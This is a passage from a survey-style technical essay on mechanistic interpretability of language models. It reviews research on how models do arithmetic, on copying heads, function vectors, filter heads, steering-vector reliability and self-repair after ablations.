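In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that four other models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. This is a large collection of simple rules that each favour a range of plausible answers.

In Llama3-8B, six attention heads are enough for addition. Three of them copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where the MLP blocks from layer 16 on produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers are needed. When Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons for every pair of numbers, many showed a clear pattern. One neuron is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the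 first number is even, when a number has a certain last digit, or when the two numbers are equal.

A few such rules can together identify an exact answer, even though no single neuron computes it. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron adds 2 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 2 to every number from 140 to 160, and a third adds 2 to every number ending in 8. The right answer, 158, gains 6, and no other number gains more than 4.

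Nikankin and colleagues matched a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated the neuron most overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule would select. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one rule. But the threshold allows quite loose matches, and the researchers wrote the rules after looking at the activation patterns. They acknowledge that other descriptions of the neurons might be closer to what the model does.

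They also report that their circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. This figure is for the circuit of heads and MLP blocks, so it doesn't mean that the rules explain 96% of the answers. It also isn't a percentage of correct answers. The measure is based on the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token. Suppose this ratio is 1 in the intact model and 0.5 when every component is set to its average (the numbers are invented). If a circuit gives the right answer a logit of 18 and a wrong answer 20, the ratio is 0.9 and the score is

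(0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

So a circuit could score 80% on a problem it gets wrong.

The ablations are better evidence for the rules. Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that followed one rule and tested the model on problems that the rule covers. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on problems outside the rule. It didn't fall further because several rules support each answer and some neurons don't respond to every problem they should. In another test, they worked out from the numbers in each problem which rules should apply, and removed only neurons that follow those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons that follow other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer in this way reduced accuracy almost to zero.

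Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had, on average, slightly more relevant neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons together gave less support to the correct answer. Mistakes therefore usually happen because the model's rules are too weak, not because it lacks a rule for the problem.

A rule that covers a small share of subtraction problems can still apply to thousands of them. If both numbers are between 0 and 300, 4,216 subtractions have a result from 150 to 180, about 9% of those with a result of zero or more. This may help explain why Li and Subramani found so few neurons that recurred across addition problems. A neuron that matters on 9% of problems would fall well short of their 50% threshold.

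### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers. They found that the vector for a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. As a increases, each cosine and sine pair moves around a circle, returning to its starting point every T steps. Combining this circular motion with the steady increase in a produces a helix.

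On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each dial, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59:

| Steps on the dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | What the total means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | the sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | the sum ends in 5 |
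| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | the last two digits are 95 |

The other dials are useful even alongside the dial with 100 steps, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that dial, compared with 36 degrees on the dial with 10 steps. An error of 5 degrees would turn 95 into 96 on the 100-step dial but leave the last digit unchanged on the 10-step dial. The term for a itself helps to distinguish 95 from 195, which have the same position on every dial.

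To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched a number's vector from one sum into another. The real vector raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. A reconstruction from the helix raised it by 7.21, and a reconstruction from powers of a, with the same number of terms, raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the vector harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

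The helix is useful beyond addition. When the task was to subtract 23, the helix reconstruction had almost the full effect of the real vector (7.05 out of 7.45). When the task was to multiply by 1.5, its effect was only 5.16 out of 7.86, less than that of a general-purpose reconstruction of the same size. The models must represent something else about numbers that matters for multiplication.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the steps of addition most closely in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 construct a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. How the MLP blocks combine the angles is unknown. They might use the identity

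cos(a + b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b)

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. Their evidence is strong for what goes into the addition and what comes out, and weaker for the claim that the model rotates anything.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Both research groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they could be describing much of the same mechanism at two levels, even though one denies that models use an algorithm for addition and the other names it. For example, a neuron might compute the cosine of 36° × (a + b − 5), which is 1 when the sum ends in 5 and 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6. If the neuron activates only when this value is above 0.9, it follows the rule "the sum ends in 5". Someone studying neurons would call this a heuristic, while someone studying representations would say that the neuron reads the sum's position on a circle.

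Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most important neurons in GPT-J respond periodically to a, b and a + b. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted curves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku look similar, with one handling the last digit precisely and another handling approximate size. In Llama 3 8B, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found mostly separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. Some features don't fit a periodic description well, such as those Anthropic's researchers found for numbers that begin with 9 or 95.

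The accounts do differ in what they predict if someone removes a part:

| Part removed | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| A single adder used for every sum | all sums fail |
| The lookup feature for 6 and 9 | the last digit is wrong when the numbers end in 6 and 9, in sums and in other texts |
| The neurons for results from 150 to 180 | accuracy falls somewhat for results in that range and very little elsewhere |
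| The dials with 2, 5 and 10 steps | the last digit becomes unreliable in every sum, but the size is about right |

Removing only the dial with 10 steps might do little, because the two smaller dials together also determine the last digit. For instance, an odd multiple of 5 must end in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the whole helix at once, so their ablation doesn't test these finer predictions.

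The evidence so far best fits a mixture. The models represent all numbers in a shared form, and many neurons apply narrow rules to it. These parts have systematic effects even though they don't make up a single procedure like the one taught at school. To predict what removing a neuron will do, a researcher needs to know which rule it applies and which problems that rule covers.

### Digits, words and code

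A model with one procedure for addition should be about as good at "forty-four plus twenty-two" as at "44 + 22", provided it can read the words. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 additions and subtractions, each written in four formats. For each format, they defined the circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the model's choice between its answer to a problem and its answer to the same problem with plus and minus swapped. They used the model's own answers rather than the correct ones because most of its answers to problems in words were wrong.

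| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would have an index of about 0.005, so all three overlaps are far above chance. But an index of 0.145 means that only about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit are also in the circuit for digits.

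Models with more overlap were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 for English and 0.58 for Spanish. The correlation for Italian (0.47) was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, this could just mean that better models have both more overlap and higher accuracy. Comparing problems within one model avoids that difficulty. Twelve of the 13 models relied significantly more on the digit circuit for English problems they got right than for those they got wrong, with a median correlation of 0.38.

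de Varda and colleagues then checked these estimates by intervening. They ran each model on the version of a problem with the opposite sign and patched in the digit circuit's activations from the original. The more this restored the model's preference for its original answer, the more likely it was to have solved the original problem. This held in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and the relationship was much weaker for random neurons.

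When a problem in words hardly engages the digit circuit, the model almost always gets it wrong, but engaging the circuit doesn't guarantee a right answer. The model's uncertainty about its next token is a simpler predictor, and in Llama-3.1-8B it accounted for about as much of the variation in accuracy as the circuit did in English (11.9% against 11.0%) and far more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). De Varda and colleagues also point out that they measured which neurons a model uses, not what those neurons compute.

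Changing the text around the numbers may alter the circuit less than writing the numbers as words. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared five variants of an arithmetic task and found no sign that any two used distinct mechanisms, although some variants of the name task did use distinct mechanisms. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared plain sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama-3 models and found a core of neurons shared by all three formats. These neurons usually followed the same kinds of rule in each format.

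Naganna and colleagues also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. But both runs used the same numbers, so the copied activations may have carried over the right answer. Researchers could test whether the shared neurons can compute the answer by correcting only the information about the two numbers that reaches those neurons in the failed run, then checking whether the model answers correctly.

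## How far the effect of one intervention extends

Changing a part that helps a model add numbers might leave its other abilities unchanged, or it might also ruin its spelling. An effect is systematic only if an account of what the part does predicts that effect across a whole class of inputs, so one successful demonstration isn't enough to show that an effect is systematic.

Suppose that removing ten heads raises a model's accuracy on 100 prompts from 60% to 80%. If the researchers chose the heads using those same prompts, the gain may not extend to others, so they need to report results on new prompts. They should also test other tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett found that the same change to a head can have different effects in different tasks, and a good account would predict those differences. The average may hide harm, since 30 prompts could have gone from wrong to right while 10 went from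 right to wrong. Removing ten random heads from the same layers might have raised accuracy to 75%, in which case most of the gain didn't depend on which heads were chosen. The researchers should also check whether the model still does well at things they weren't trying to change.

Merullo and colleagues partly met this standard by using the circuit from the name task to predict how a repair would work in the colour task. Later studies have tested many more relations and tasks. Where their predictions fail, the model may not reuse the part, the intervention may have had unintended effects, or the description of the part may be wrong.

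### Copying an irrelevant answer

If a prompt reads "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a language model becomes more likely to continue with "Tokyo", even though the right answer is "Beijing". This tendency to repeat an irrelevant earlier answer is an example of contextual entrainment. Earlier researchers found attention heads whose removal reduces it, and argued that these heads are largely specific to one relation, such as a country and its capital.

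*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) tested that claim in Llama-3.1-8B with 19 relations from four families: associations (a sport and its equipment), attributes (a fruit and its colour), parts and wholes (a wheel and a car), and categories (a sparrow and a bird). Every distractor was a true statement about something else, so no false claim competed with the model's own knowledge.

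They measured the margin M, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the distractor. The harm from the distractor is

D = M(clean prompt) − M(prompt with distractor)

and the normalised recovery after removing a set of heads is

R = [M(prompt with distractor, heads removed) − M(prompt with distractor)] / D

If the margin is 4 on the clean prompt and 1 with the distractor, and removing the heads raises it to 3, then R is 2/3. An R of 1 means the margin returns to its value on the clean prompt.

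R is meaningless when the distractor does no harm, so Zheng and Shi kept only cases in which the model preferred the right answer on the clean prompt and the distractor lowered the margin by at least 0.5. Of 2,280 test cases, 1,722 passed, though fewer than half of the cases about attributes did.

Zheng and Shi used a training procedure to score each head by how much setting its output to zero would restore the margin, then removed the 80 highest-scoring heads out of 1,024. They ran this search on each relation, on each family, and on a balanced mixture of all the relations, and tested the results on separate examples. They also ranked heads by how often the 19 single-relation searches had found them.

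| The 80 heads removed | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|
| from the search over mixed relations | 1.46 |
| from the search on the relation being tested | 1.40 |
| found most often across the separate searches | 1.35 |
| from the search on that relation's family | 1.31 |
| rarely found in the separate searches | 0.08 |
| random | −0.09 |
| random, from the same layers | −0.32 |

The low scores for random heads matter because removing 80 heads is drastic enough that it might have disrupted copying whichever heads were removed. The contrast between frequently and rarely found heads is good evidence that the separate searches found something in common.

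Zheng and Shi report that 75 of the 80 heads from the mixed search also appeared in at least one single-relation set, but about 63 would be expected by chance, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 79% of all heads. The average overlap is more convincing, since the mixed set shared an average of 33 heads with each single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

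Copying heads found on one relation also help recover the lost margin on others. Heads found on a relation from a different family recovered 0.84 of it on average, compared with 0.96 for heads from another relation in the same family and 1.40 for heads from the same relation. If every relation had its own copying heads, the heads found for capitals should do nothing for colours.

Some relations are easier to repair than others, so Zheng and Shi also subtracted each target's average recovery across all the sets. On this scale, transfer to a different family scored −0.05, transfer within a family +0.07 and transfer to the same relation +0.51. The 0.12 difference between the first two is barely distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.236), so a relation's family may matter very little, although the exact relation clearly matters.

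Zheng and Shi conclude that a set of heads found on one relation combines a large component shared by all the relations with smaller ones for the family and the relation. They removed these components in different combinations. On average, removing the shared component added 2.9 to the margin, removing the family component added 1.0, and removing the relation component added 1.2. Adding these effects together accounted for 57% of the variation in the results, and allowing for interactions raised this only to 58%. So the components hardly interact, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

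Removing heads outside the shared component can have a similar effect. Zheng and Shi excluded all 80 heads of the mixed set from the family rankings and removed the next 80 instead, which still recovered 0.96 on average. The copying therefore depends on well over 80 heads, and the boundary of the shared group comes partly from the decision to stop at 80.

### Why recovery can exceed 1

Removing the heads changes the margin partly by undoing the copying and partly in ways unrelated to the distractor. R measures the total change, so a recovery of 1.46 can't mean that 146% of the copying was undone.

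On average, the distractor lowered the margin by 3.86, and removing the mixed set raised it by 4.90, which is 1.04 more than the distractor had lowered it. On clean prompts, where there is nothing to copy, Zheng and Shi report a harm of −0.99 from removing the mixed set and +0.52 from removing random heads. A negative harm presumably means that the margin rose, in which case a general rise of about 1 would explain nearly all of the 1.04 difference.

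A gentler intervention supports this reading. Zheng and Shi replaced the heads' outputs at the last position with those from the clean prompt, instead of setting them to zero. This recovered 60% of the lost margin in 100 test cases, compared with 6.5% for rarely found heads. The main experiment changed the heads at every position, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 60%. But 60% is a safer estimate of how much of the distractor's effect reaches the answer through these heads at the last position.

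Removing the mixed set did little harm to ordinary answers. On a separate collection of relations with no distractors, the intact model had the right answer among its top three choices 82.9% of the time. This rose to 84.1% without the mixed set, but fell to an average of 78.5% when a single-relation set was removed instead. Removing the set found on capitals lowered it to 72.3% and cut the model's score for naming a star's constellation from 85.6% to 41.7%. Removing the mixed set raised the constellation score slightly.

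A search on one relation may pick up heads that recall facts as well as heads that copy. In a search over mixed relations, a head scores well only if removing it helps with many of them, which favours the copying heads. So, at least for this problem, it was easier to intervene cleanly on the shared copying heads than on the specialised recall heads.

However, models also need to copy from context, and the intervention impaired some of that ability. It did not affect few-shot spelling correction or translation. But when the model had to learn an arbitrary mapping from examples in the prompt, the share of cases where the right answer was among its top ten choices fell from 66.9% to 61.0%.

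Zheng and Shi found similar patterns in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but lacked the resources to test larger models. Their prompts follow fixed templates and have single-token answers, so the results may not hold for long documents. Recovery for categories fell from 1.72 to 0.97 when the template's wording changed.

They also point out that removing heads doesn't reveal what algorithm the heads follow. An induction head would promote "Tokyo" in the example because "Tokyo" followed the earlier "is". The 80 heads might do this, or they might promote "Tokyo" because it is a capital city. A researcher could distinguish the two by keeping the distractor but rewording it so that a different token comes before "Tokyo".

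### Carrying a task into another prompt

Removing heads tests whether a model needs them. Copying some heads' outputs from one prompt into another tests a more specific prediction about what the new answer should be.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Eric Todd and colleagues, was an early demonstration. It uses few-shot prompts, such as a list of words paired with their opposites that ends with a new word. For each task t, the researchers averaged the output of every head h at the last token over many such prompts to get ā_h(t).

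They then needed to know which heads carry the task. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might come with "short", which made the task hard to infer. They restored one head at a time to its average from the proper prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the ten with the largest average effect across all tasks. The function vector is the sum of their averages:

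v_t = Σ_h ā_h(t)

The ten heads are the same for every task and only their outputs differ, so a function vector is a direct test of shared components. The researchers added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

| Prompt | GPT-J alone | With the function vector |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
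| No examples, 20 new layouts | 6.2% | 40.0% |
| Shuffled answers, 20 new layouts | 32.3% | 76.2% |

These are average accuracies over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translation. They cover only words that the model handles correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The new layouts, which changed details such as the punctuation between words, lowered accuracy and made it much more variable. On prompts without examples, the standard deviation was 16.7 points, compared with 1.7 for the original layout.

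The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When the opening of a sentence called for a word's meaning, GPT-J alone almost never gave the opposite, but with the antonym vector it did so 46–68% of the time, depending on the sentence. With the French vector, it gave "tous les jours" as the meaning of "daily". Sometimes it then translated the entire sentence, so "translate this word" is too narrow a description of what the vector does.

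If function vectors behave like true components of a task, it should be possible to build one for a task that nobody has extracted. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists of words, combining three vectors to get a fourth:

v(last item, capital) = v(last item, copy) + v(first item, capital) − v(first item, copy)

Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the model should now answer "Paris". With the combined vector, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 15% with the vector extracted directly for this task and 32% with ten worked examples. But for French translation, the model was right only 6% of the time with the same sum, compared with 16% with the directly extracted vector. The effects are systematic for some combinations of tasks, and the account doesn't predict which.

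A successful transfer also doesn't identify a unique set of heads, because different sets can trigger the same task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* uses a different method to extract function vectors from GPT-J, choosing the heads whose outputs depart furthest from a predicted average. For one task, only two of the ten heads it chose were among the ten chosen by the original method. The new vector scored 0.37 in the transfer test, compared with 0.27 for the original.

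### Filter heads

A function vector represents a whole task, and researchers can't yet explain much of what happens after they insert it. They have a more precise account of filter heads. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list of items followed by a question, such as which item is a fruit. They found heads in the middle layers that attend from the end of the prompt to whichever item fits.

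In their account, the head's query at the end of the prompt represents the criterion ("is it a fruit?"), while the key at each item represents what the item is. To test this, they saved the query from a prompt asking for a fruit and inserted it into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. If the account is right, the model should choose the fruit in the second list. That answer is wrong for both prompts, like "beer" in the lookback experiment.

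Changing one head was often too weak to alter the model's choice, because other heads still carried the original criterion. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore used a training procedure to find a set of heads that works together. It selected 79, less than 2% of the total. They found these heads using only questions about types of object, then tested them on others:

| Criterion | How often the model chose the predicted item |
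|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| The country of a landmark | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

Prompting the model to recall facts about the items improved the results for nationality and landmarks by about 10 points. This fits the account, because a query for "is French" can't match the right person if the keys don't contain anyone's nationality. The failure on rhymes limits the account without refuting it, since these heads filter by meaning and something else must handle sound.

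Further tests support the idea that queries and keys have separate roles. When the researchers inserted the fruit query and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. When they added the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together, it chose an item of either type in 65% of cases. The fruit query still worked 80% of the time when it came from a prompt whose list contained no fruit, so it isn't a copy of an answer.

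The queries also transferred well to lists in other formats and languages. Transfer to other tasks was more mixed. The same heads worked for several tasks that involve selecting an item, such as giving the first or last match. But queries transferred poorly to and from those two tasks, perhaps because their queries also contained "first" or "last". The selection heads failed when the model had to count matching items, although the heads found on counting worked to some extent for selection.

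Removing heads gave similar results. The model selected the right item 22.5% of the time without its filter heads, compared with 99.6% without the same number of randomly chosen heads. With the filter heads removed, it still scored 90% at counting the matching items and 99% at saying whether there were any. It can evidently do these two tasks without the filter heads, even though both involve finding matches.

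In the most instructive failure, the question came before the list, and inserting the query had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that, with the question already available, the model marks each item as a match or not while processing the list and then only needs to find the mark at the end.

They tested this by replacing the vectors at each item with vectors from runs that asked about something else. The replacements left only one item with a mark, and that item answered neither of the two questions in the main experiment. They also inserted the final tokens' vectors from the other question. When they did this in the early to middle layers, the model consistently chose the marked item, but not when the question came after the list.

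Because the model has two methods, the failure is evidence against the broader claim that filter heads are how the model filters a list, but not against the reuse of filter heads across lists and criteria. An account that includes the question's position as a variable predicts whether changing the query should work.

### From counting letters to weighing reports

The tests of filter heads moved between tasks all in ordinary language. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* makes a larger change in input, choosing heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated letters and then testing them on written reports.

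Each of the first prompts contained 200 letters, some B and some C, and asked for one of two words. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changed how strongly the model favoured one word over the other, though neither was correct. The researchers looked for a small set of heads for which removal would shrink this change in preference, and patching in their average outputs on prompts with the opposite balance of letters would reproduce it.

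The new task gave the model sixteen reports about something like whether an item was open or closed, and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. "The item is not closed" counted as support for "open", so the model couldn't succeed by counting how often each word occurred. It answered 77.2% of the questions correctly. Removing eight heads chosen on the letter prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing heads chosen on the reports lowered it by 15.2.

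The researchers summarise the transfer with a ratio. They average the scores for removal and recovery, subtract the average for random heads, and compare the transferred heads with those chosen on the reports:

(0.4455 − 0.0655) / (0.75 − 0.0655) = 0.555

After correcting for chance, the transferred heads had a little over half the effect of the best available set of eight. In a larger version of the experiment, this ratio was between 0.44 and 0.56 for three small models, although the choice of heads came from a single run and the averages have no confidence intervals.

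The transfer could also come from the answer format alone, since both kinds of prompt ended in "yes" or "no". Tests with other answer words suggest that the format matters. Heads chosen with the answers "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" removed 64%. If the heads only compared the two counts, changing the answer words should have made less difference.

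In a wider scan of 1,024 combinations of letter order and answer words, one fixed set of heads per letter order removed at least 85% of the effect and recovered at least 70% in only 6% of cases. The sets may still have a partial effect in the other cases, because these thresholds are high. The experiment is therefore evidence that some heads are used for both kinds of prompt, but it doesn't yet support a single description of what those heads do in both.

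### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Steering vectors are popular because they are easy to make. For example, to make a model more agreeable, a researcher collects multiple-choice questions that each have one agreeable and one disagreeable answer. For each question, she subtracts the residual stream at the disagreeable answer from the residual stream at the agreeable one. She averages these differences to get a vector v, then adds λ·v to the residual stream on new questions. A negative λ should make the model less agreeable.

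Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 sets of questions about personality traits and other behaviours, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They tried seven values of λ between −1.5 and 1.5. For each question, they measured the model's preference for the target answer as a logit difference at each λ, fitted a line to these values, and called its slope the steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the target answer.

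For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. For several, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. The mean can hide this, because a vector with a slope of 1.5 on half of the questions and −0.5 on the other half has a mean slope of 0.5 and appears to work.

One cause of this variation was the format of the questions. The researchers had randomised whether the target answer was "A" or "B", and whether it was "Yes" or "No", so that the vector wouldn't simply stand for a letter or a word. But some models were still much easier to steer when the target answer was a particular letter, such as "B", and which letter was easier depended on the behaviour. These biases explained a large part of the variation in some sets of questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

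Tan and colleagues also extracted vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts with added instructions to show more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the ordinary prompts tended to work on the modified ones, but less well on average, particularly in Qwen. They transferred better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

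Later work suggests that the problem usually isn't inaccurate vectors caused by too few examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for most sets of questions, a vector from 150 examples points in almost the same direction as one from 500, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. But the vector is an average, so it can be stable and still be a poor guide to single cases. If two-thirds of the questions call for a push in one direction and the rest for a push in the other, more examples will only give a more exact estimate of a vector that is wrong for a third of the questions.

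These failures are mainly evidence that the vector is misdescribed. The difference between two answers includes everything that distinguishes them, and nobody has shown that the model uses the resulting direction to represent agreeableness. This is less of a concern for function vectors and the queries of filter heads, because researchers first tested which heads had the right causal effect. A failed steering vector is therefore weak evidence against reuse. It would be stronger evidence if the trait turned out to consist of several behaviours that the model handles separately, which is one explanation Tan and colleagues suggest.

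### When other parts compensate

Sometimes the description is right but the expected effect doesn't appear because other parts of the network compensate for the intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer is removed, another layer can change its output and partly make up for the loss. Backup heads, which take over when the usual heads are missing, are another form of this self-repair.

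Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads on ordinary text rather than on one specially chosen task. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared two quantities. The first is the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to the logit of the right token. The second is the change in the logit after the rest of the model has responded:

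self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Changes in the rest of the model have compensated for 60% of the head's contribution.

Researchers found self-repair, in which a model compensates for the removal of a head, for many later heads across several families of models. It was usually incomplete and very uneven. For the same head, the model might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so removing the head improved the prediction there. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the size of the direct effect had no clear relationship to the effect of removing the head.

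Part of the repair needs no backup mechanism at all. Before a transformer converts the final vector into logits, it divides the vector by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every other contribution grows. If no later part responds, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

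Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

The problem can be especially bad when researchers set a head's output to zero. Zeroing one head that Rushing and Nanda examined sometimes raised the logit of the right token, even though the head had been supporting that token. Zheng and Shi's main results also come from setting heads to zero, so their check with outputs from clean prompts is valuable. Their use of a logit difference also helps, because rescaling changes a small difference between two logits only slightly.

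Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the output of earlier components. When an earlier component is removed, these neurons cancel less, which partly makes up for the loss. A few neurons account for most of this repair on any given prompt, but which ones they are varies between prompts.

Self-repair is a problem with the intervention, and doesn't show that a head's job differs between tasks or that its description is wrong. A researcher can reduce the problem by measuring the head's direct effect as well as the final answer, or by changing, at the same time, all the heads that do the same job, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did. But to predict the effect of removing a head, a researcher must also know about neurons that aren't included in the head's description, because the result depends on them too.
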